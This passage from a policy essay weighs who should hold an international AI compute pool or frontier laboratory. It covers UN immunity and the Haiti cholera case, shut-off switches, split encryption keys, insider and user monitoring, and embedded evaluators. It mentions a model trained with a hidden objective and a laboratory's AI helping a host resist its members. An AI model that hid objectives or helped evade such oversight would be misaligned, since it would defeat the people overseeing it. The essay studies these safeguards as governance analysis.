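| Single government | Its leader, ruling party or favoured companies | An instruction to officials | Courts, legislators and journalists, where they are free to act |

Kuziemko and Werker's results offer a rare comparison between a government acting directly and the same government working through international agencies. In busy years, a Council seat brought more than five times as much extra aid from the United States as from the UN. The percentage increase in UN aid was also less than a third of that in American aid. The ratio is rough because the two datasets cover different years and count aid differently, but it suggests that American influence was weaker when it worked through agencies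 that also had to satisfy other members.

That protection shrinks as earmarking grows. If donors decide in advance how a pool will use four-fifths of its machines, each donor's share works much like a national programme. Dreher, Lang and colleagues' findings also suggest that governments use international bodies for the favours they would least like to defend at home. An international pool might therefore be used for fewer political favours than a national one, but those favours might be harder to detect.

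Few people would call a company captured for putting its shareholders first, since it was set up to do that, but a university can still be priced out of the market as a result. Companies also have to follow their home government's orders, as Anthropic did over export controls. But their customers can usually sue them, whereas many international bodies have legal immunity in national courts. A single government is even easier to steer, because its leader can redirect the machines without persuading any other country.

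An international body looks like the safer holder for a pool that gives researchers in poorer countries a few per cent of the world's computing power, provided that most of the body's money is core funding. If a state, donor or supplier captured a pool of that size, the pool would waste money and treat some applicants unfairly, but those applicants could still look for computing power elsewhere.

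A frontier laboratory would be worth far more effort to capture than the IAEA, and its strongest member would have the most reason to intervene when independence mattered most. The other members would have reason to resist, as some did for ElBaradei at the IAEA. They could better protect the laboratory's director if they had their own chips and models.

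## Could legal and technical safeguards prevent misuse?

Most members of a shared laboratory would have few chips of their own, so they would have to rely on treaties, locks and inspectors to prevent misuse. A host state could seize the machines, insiders could keep the best AI for themselves, members could use the pool against other countries, and approved users could do harm with their machine time.

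| Threat | Safeguards that would help most | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A host state seizes the machines | Legal immunity, sites in several countries, shut-off switches, divided keys | The host cuts off the electricity, or runs its own models on the chips |
| Insiders keep the best AI for themselves | Usage logs, work split between teams, outside evaluators | A director who no longer needs the staff removes the checks |
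| Members turn the pool against others | Divided keys, some of them held by outsiders, and notice before any cut-off | Enough key-holders agree to the attack |
| Approved users do harm | Checks on applicants, monitoring, published allocations | A harmful project looks ordinary until it is finished |

### What immunity would protect

The UN's legal protection comes from the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946). National courts cannot hear a case against the UN unless it expressly waives its immunity. Police may not enter its premises without permission, and governments may not search, requisition or confiscate its property anywhere. If the UN owned a data centre, the host government could not lawfully seize the chips, even in a crisis.

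This protection covers only what belongs to the UN. If the pool rented its machines from a cloud company, the host country could presumably requisition them like any other private property. The UN's documents would still be protected, and these might include data on rented servers, though the 1946 convention predates such servers. A coalition outside the UN, such as MacAskill's, would have to write similar protections into its own treaty.

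The convention also exempts the UN from restrictions on goods it imports or exports for its official use, so the UN could argue that it needs no American export licence for its chips. The United States could reply that machines for university researchers are not for official use, and NVIDIA could still decline to sell.

If a host broke its promises, the UN could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. But a government could start using seized chips long before the court answered. In August 1998, the UN asked the court whether Malaysian judges had to respect the immunity of a UN human rights expert whom companies were suing, and the court took almost nine months to answer that they did. Some authorities also ignore the rules altogether. In Yemen, the Houthi movement, which controls the capital, has raided UN offices and detained dozens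 of UN staff.

A pool would therefore need a more detailed agreement with each host state. The 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters in New York requires American authorities to treat the UN's need for electricity and water in a shortage as equal to that of essential government agencies. A data centre would need at least that promise. The new agreement could also let the body running the pool ship its chips abroad at any time and send disputes to arbitrators within days. A determined government could still break all of these terms, but its officials would know that they had been ordered to act illegally, and other states would have clear grounds for retaliating.

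### Haiti and the cost of immunity

Immunity also protects the UN from legal claims by people it has harmed. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, days after UN peacekeepers arrived from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. A contractor had emptied the waste tanks at their camp, and sewage flowed into a river that many Haitians used for water. Alston's report to the General Assembly, *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2016), put the toll at 9,145 deaths and almost 780,000 infections by May 2016.

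In November 2011 about 5,000 victims asked the UN for a fair hearing, compensation, preventive measures and a public apology. The UN took sixteen months to reply. The 1946 convention requires it to provide some way of settling private claims, but its lawyers said these claims were not private, because considering them would mean reviewing "political and policy matters". The UN also refused a mediator and would not meet the victims' representatives. Alston found the legal argument wholly unconvincing. The UN often settles claims for negligence, such as those from traffic accidents, and a company that polluted a river would face the same kind of claim.

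The victims sued in New York and lost. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit held that the UN keeps its immunity even if it fails to provide the settlement procedure that the convention requires. The panel did not decide whether the UN had broken the convention, because individuals could not raise that question unless a state had objected, and no state had. The American government had asked the court to rule for the UN.

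The UN apologised that December and promised help. It initially sought $400 million over two years but raised only $20.5 million in about three, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Rights group blasts UN for Haiti cholera inaction* (2020). UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that the UN's cholera fund for Haiti had received $21.9 million by the end of 2025, or about $28 for each infection recorded by May 2016. The fund received no contributions in 2025 and ended the year with 56 cents. Haiti received some money for fighting cholera in other ways, but that money did not provide the victims with a hearing.

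People harmed by a UN compute pool could have the same experience. Suppose the pool's staff ignore several warnings about an approved team, which then builds a tool that shuts down a hospital's computers. The patients' families would probably sue. The pool's lawyers could call the decision to give the team computing time a policy matter, and an American court would have to dismiss the case. The families would then need a government willing to object on their behalf.

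### What outside accountability would require

The founders could avoid this by creating an independent claims panel before the pool opened. The panel, not the pool's own lawyers, would decide which claims qualified. It would also need its own money, because a UN waiver of immunity does not let a court seize UN property to pay a claim. Setting aside 1% of the 64-megawatt pool's yearly cost would provide about $5.4 million a year. That would cover small claims but not a disaster, so the pool would also need insurance.

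Governments might fear that claims would bring unlimited costs. The General Assembly addressed this fear for peacekeeping in 1998 by limiting the size of claims and the time people have to make them. Alston argues that paying such claims would help preserve the UN's immunity, since national courts are more likely to question that immunity when victims have nowhere else to seek compensation.

A body outside the UN might have less protection in court. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, had no more immunity under American law than a foreign government. People can sue foreign governments over some commercial activities. The Indian villagers who had sued the corporation over a power station later lost, because most of the conduct they complained about took place in India. A coalition's founders could also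 give their laboratory full immunity by treaty.

Immunity could hinder the response to misuse by the body's own officials. If a director locked out the board and refused to switch off a model, the host country's police could not lawfully enter UN premises without the UN's consent. The Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests, but the decision could take too long. The host-state agreement could instead let a few named members authorise the police to enter. The group would have to be small enough to decide quickly, but large enough that the host could not easily arrange the authorisation itself.

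### Sites in several countries

Spreading the chips over several countries limits how many any one host can seize, but it also adds hosts that might seize some. If the 95,000 chips that $3 billion could buy were split equally among five countries, each host could seize 19,000. If each host had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, a pool at a single site would have a 2% chance of losing everything. A pool spread over five sites would have an almost 10% chance of losing at least a fifth of its chips, but almost no chance of losing them all at once.

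Large cloud companies already operate across many countries, so the safeguard of spreading computing power across borders exists at full scale. It suits a pool of small projects, which can run at any site, better than a frontier laboratory, because chips that train one model together should be close to each other. Under Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, half the computing power would be in the United States, so an American government that seized that half would still have an enormous laboratory.

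### Shut-off switches

Forethought would therefore give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that shut down the data centres. The plan leaves open whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, Japan could stop an American seizure without persuading anyone else, but any founder could also stop the project by mistake or threaten to stop it during a trade dispute. If each founder had a 2% chance of causing a needless shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 17%. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce this to about 1%, provided they decided independently, but a founder that saw the danger first could no longer act alone.

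One compromise would let a single founder stop the machines for two days but require four founders to keep them off longer. That would work for a dispute about safety, but it would be a poor response to a seizure, because the machines would come back on after two days under the control of whoever had taken the building. After a seizure, the machines should stay off until most founders agree to restart them.

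Remote switches also conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends disconnecting the data centres from outside networks so that spies cannot reach the models. This would rule out a remote switch, so even the American president would have to stop a training run through a designated person on the staff. In an international project, founders outside the host country would depend on that person to obey them while the host's soldiers were in the building.

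Chips that need a licence to operate could partly solve this problem. If each licence lasted a month and staff could bring in the next one by hand, the founders would not need a network connection. They could stop the machines by withholding the next licence, although a government that seized the machines could still use them for up to a month. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, think such chips are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy. Companies can easily pause their own training runs today, but no group of governments appears to have a shared way to shut down a frontier data centre.

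### Dividing the key to a model

A government that seized the machines would also want the model weights. Forethought proposes encrypting them so that nobody can read them unless six of the nine founders agree. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key in this way since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method based on curves. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a quintic, a curve of degree five. The key is the height at which a secret quintic crosses the vertical axis, and each founder gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders can work out the curve and find the key, but five cannot, because for every possible height, some quintic passes through their five points.

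If nine members each hold one piece of a key and any six pieces are enough to use it, any four members can block its use by refusing, and the key still works if three pieces are lost. A higher threshold makes it harder for a thief to collect enough pieces, but it also lets fewer members stop the whole project.

To see how fast one risk replaces the other, suppose one of nine founders seizes the machines and holds its own piece of the key. Assume each of the other eight has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure. Assume also that in ordinary times, when the project has a good reason to unlock a model, each of the nine has a 20% chance of refusing or being unreachable.

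| Pieces needed | Holders who can block | Chance that the seizing founder gets enough pieces | Chance that an ordinary request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 9 | 1 | Under 0.001% | 87% |

A threshold of six looks sensible on these invented numbers, but they hold only if each founder decides independently. The United States and its four Five Eyes partners would have five pieces between them. If those four partners always made the same choice, the chance of a successful American seizure with a threshold of six would rise from 1% to about 12%. The four chip-supply countries could block any request by acting together. When the founders set the threshold, they should therefore also consider who is likely to side with whom.

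The key could also give countries outside the coalition some protection. Suppose the founders created three more pieces, gave them to non-members, and required ten of the twelve to unlock a model. The nine founders would then need at least one outsider, which would make it harder to use the model against the rest of the world. But any three holders could block access, so the founders would probably resist. If they instead required six founders and one outsider, it would take four founders or all three outsiders to block access.

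Organisations already divide keys to protect small secrets. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, has given seven people around the world pieces of a key that protects a backup, and any five could restore it together. Dividing control of a frontier model between governments is still only a proposal, and Forethought makes it conditional on technical feasibility. Protecting the model in use would be harder than splitting the key, because a model must be unlocked to run, and a laboratory with paying users would have working copies on thousands of chips every day. Some recent NVIDIA chips can keep a customer's data encrypted outside the processor while they work on it. That helps against a cloud company that tries to look at the data, but it is much less certain to stop a government that controls the building and has months to try.

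Dividing the keys among several parties would do very little to prevent misuse of a pool that only shares machine time, because a host could seize the chips and run its own models on them.

### Checks on the people inside

An insider could misuse a laboratory's AI systems using access the laboratory has already granted. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends setting rules on what AI systems may do, enforcing those rules with technical measures, and giving outsiders enough power to resist anyone who breaks them. The systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or build hidden loyalties into them. The laboratory should log how its staff use its models and review the logs for signs of misuse.

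The report also proposes dividing the work so that no single team controls a model from start to finish. Several people would review all the code, and different teams would write the rules for the model's behaviour, prepare the training data and run the training. The laboratory would then compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store it in several places. In an international laboratory, every member could keep a copy of the fingerprint. A health ministry's own technicians could then check that the ministry had received the model the auditors approved. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had changed the model since the audit, but the auditors could still have missed a problem.

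Auditors work more effectively when they have more access. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Members should therefore insist that auditors see the data and the code, even if the laboratory considers them its most valuable secrets.

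Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a project run by the American government: rules for reporting dangers, procedures for pausing, a board with binding powers, separate teams for auditing and estimating risk, a unit to track rival countries and plan for crises, research on verifying treaties, and limits on AI that does AI research.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, but would have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within the hour. Extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota similarly lets factory workers stop a production line. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage of a model's life, including the start of training and the first internal use. Before each vote, the technical teams would have to show, with evidence, that going ahead was safe.

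These rules would slow the project considerably. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers cannot yet produce such evidence for models much more capable than today's, so following the rules would probably mean pausing. The plan also limits how much AI may speed up research, because if AI made development thirty times faster, people might have to spend thirty times as many hours checking its work.

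Most of these features could work in an international laboratory, but the designers would have to replace the American institutions behind them. The board's authority would come from a treaty instead of an act of Congress. Warnings would have to reach all the members at once, or the first government to hear of a new capability could exploit it before the others knew. Employees who reported dangers would need protection that the laboratory's legal immunity could not override, such as an outside tribunal. The plan for responding to an attempted takeover by insiders would be harder to adapt, because it may involve sending in the military and an international laboratory has no army. Hastings-Woodhouse also sets aside the concentration of power, so the seven features mostly protect against accidents and theft, and a project with an honest board could still be far too powerful.

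### Watching the users

A pool's operators can monitor its users without inspecting everything they do. They can record how many chips each user has running, how much electricity those chips draw and how much data they exchange. Operators could often tell from these records that a team approved to run a small language model was training a large one, but not whether a team looking for flaws in hospital software planned to repair them.

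The operators would have to inspect users' work to detect misuse, and even then they might not be sure. Forethought points out that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, and recommends that reviewers know each user's role and duties. Closer inspection would also let a government with a contact on the staff see more of users' work. The operators could limit close inspection to projects with an obvious potential for harm and give reviewers no access to the rest.

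Reviewing logs afterwards works best against harm that takes many steps, and would probably catch someone who spent three weeks adapting a model for extortion. It would do much less about a user who needed one dangerous answer or had already downloaded the finished weights. For the riskiest projects, the pool's operators could let users run a model on the pool's machines but not download it.

Publishing the allocations would let outsiders check the operators as well. Suppose the awards accounted for 90,000 of the pool's 95,000 chips, but the electricity bills suggested that all 95,000 were running. By the arithmetic in MIRI's draft treaty, 5,000 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in a little over two days. The unaccounted-for chips might have an innocent explanation, such as repairs or tests, but outsiders would know to ask about them. Public data centres could start publishing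 these figures now, since they already keep the records. They would have to delay some entries or leave details out of them, because a list of every team that works on software flaws would help criminals choose which teams to steal from.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask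 for a delay.

This is the best evidence so far that outsiders can work inside a frontier laboratory, and an international laboratory could adopt the same arrangement from its first day. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR's staff can only report what they find. The arrangements are also too new for anyone to know what happens when a report embarrasses the company.

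The members of an international laboratory could appoint its evaluators and give them the right to call an emergency vote. Several groups of evaluators would be safer than one, because a single group could miss the same problem everywhere it worked. Paying them from a fund that the director did not control would also be safer.

### What stops a powerful project from ignoring its rules?

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson put this question to supporters of a single project and said they had seen no plans that came close to answering it. One way to test the safeguards is to imagine that the director of an international laboratory, backed by its host, tells the board it may no longer see the newest model.

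The evaluators would report this, and the board would probably order the director to back down. If the director refused, the staff could stop work, unless AI had already replaced most of them. The members could sue, but the laboratory has legal immunity, and even if they overcame it, the court would have no police to enforce its ruling. The members could also withhold their pieces of the key, which would protect stored models but not stop the copies already running. They could shut down the sites outside the host country. After that, they would have to rely on trade sanctions or force, and by then the laboratory's AI might be helping the host country resist both.

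Each of these steps works better before the laboratory has a large advantage, so the members would have to act on early and ambiguous signs. A director could make that difficult by asking for one small exception at a time. The members might accept a two-week delay in seeing a model, then a month's delay, and never think any single exception serious enough to justify closing a project that had cost them billions.

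Forethought's report on coups concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but gives two reasons to build them anyway. First, some safeguards can't be changed without another party's consent, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. Second, many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity came up, so even a removable safeguard could prevent the attempt. The second reason is plausible for an ambitious official who drifts into a position of power, but less reassuring about someone who has planned a takeover for years.

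The members could guard against misuse by making the laboratory's powers expire unless they renewed them. They could pay its costs every three months, issue chip licences for a month at a time and require six founders to approve each new model. A director who ignored the rules would then need the members' help to keep operating. For a one-gigawatt laboratory, each quarterly payment would be about $2.1 billion, which few hosts would want to replace alone. These safeguards would work only while the laboratory needed the members' money and chips. A laboratory whose AI earned more than it cost could manage without their payments, and the host could offer it chips without licences.

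If the project stopped obeying its members despite these safeguards, they would need a rival with AI of similar quality to turn to. This is one reason Hadshar and Davidson trust competition more than written safeguards. A legal monopoly would leave the members without such a rival.

A small pool that trained no frontier models would be much easier to restrain. If its director ignored the rules, the members could stop funding it, and the director would have to cover its large electricity costs without them.
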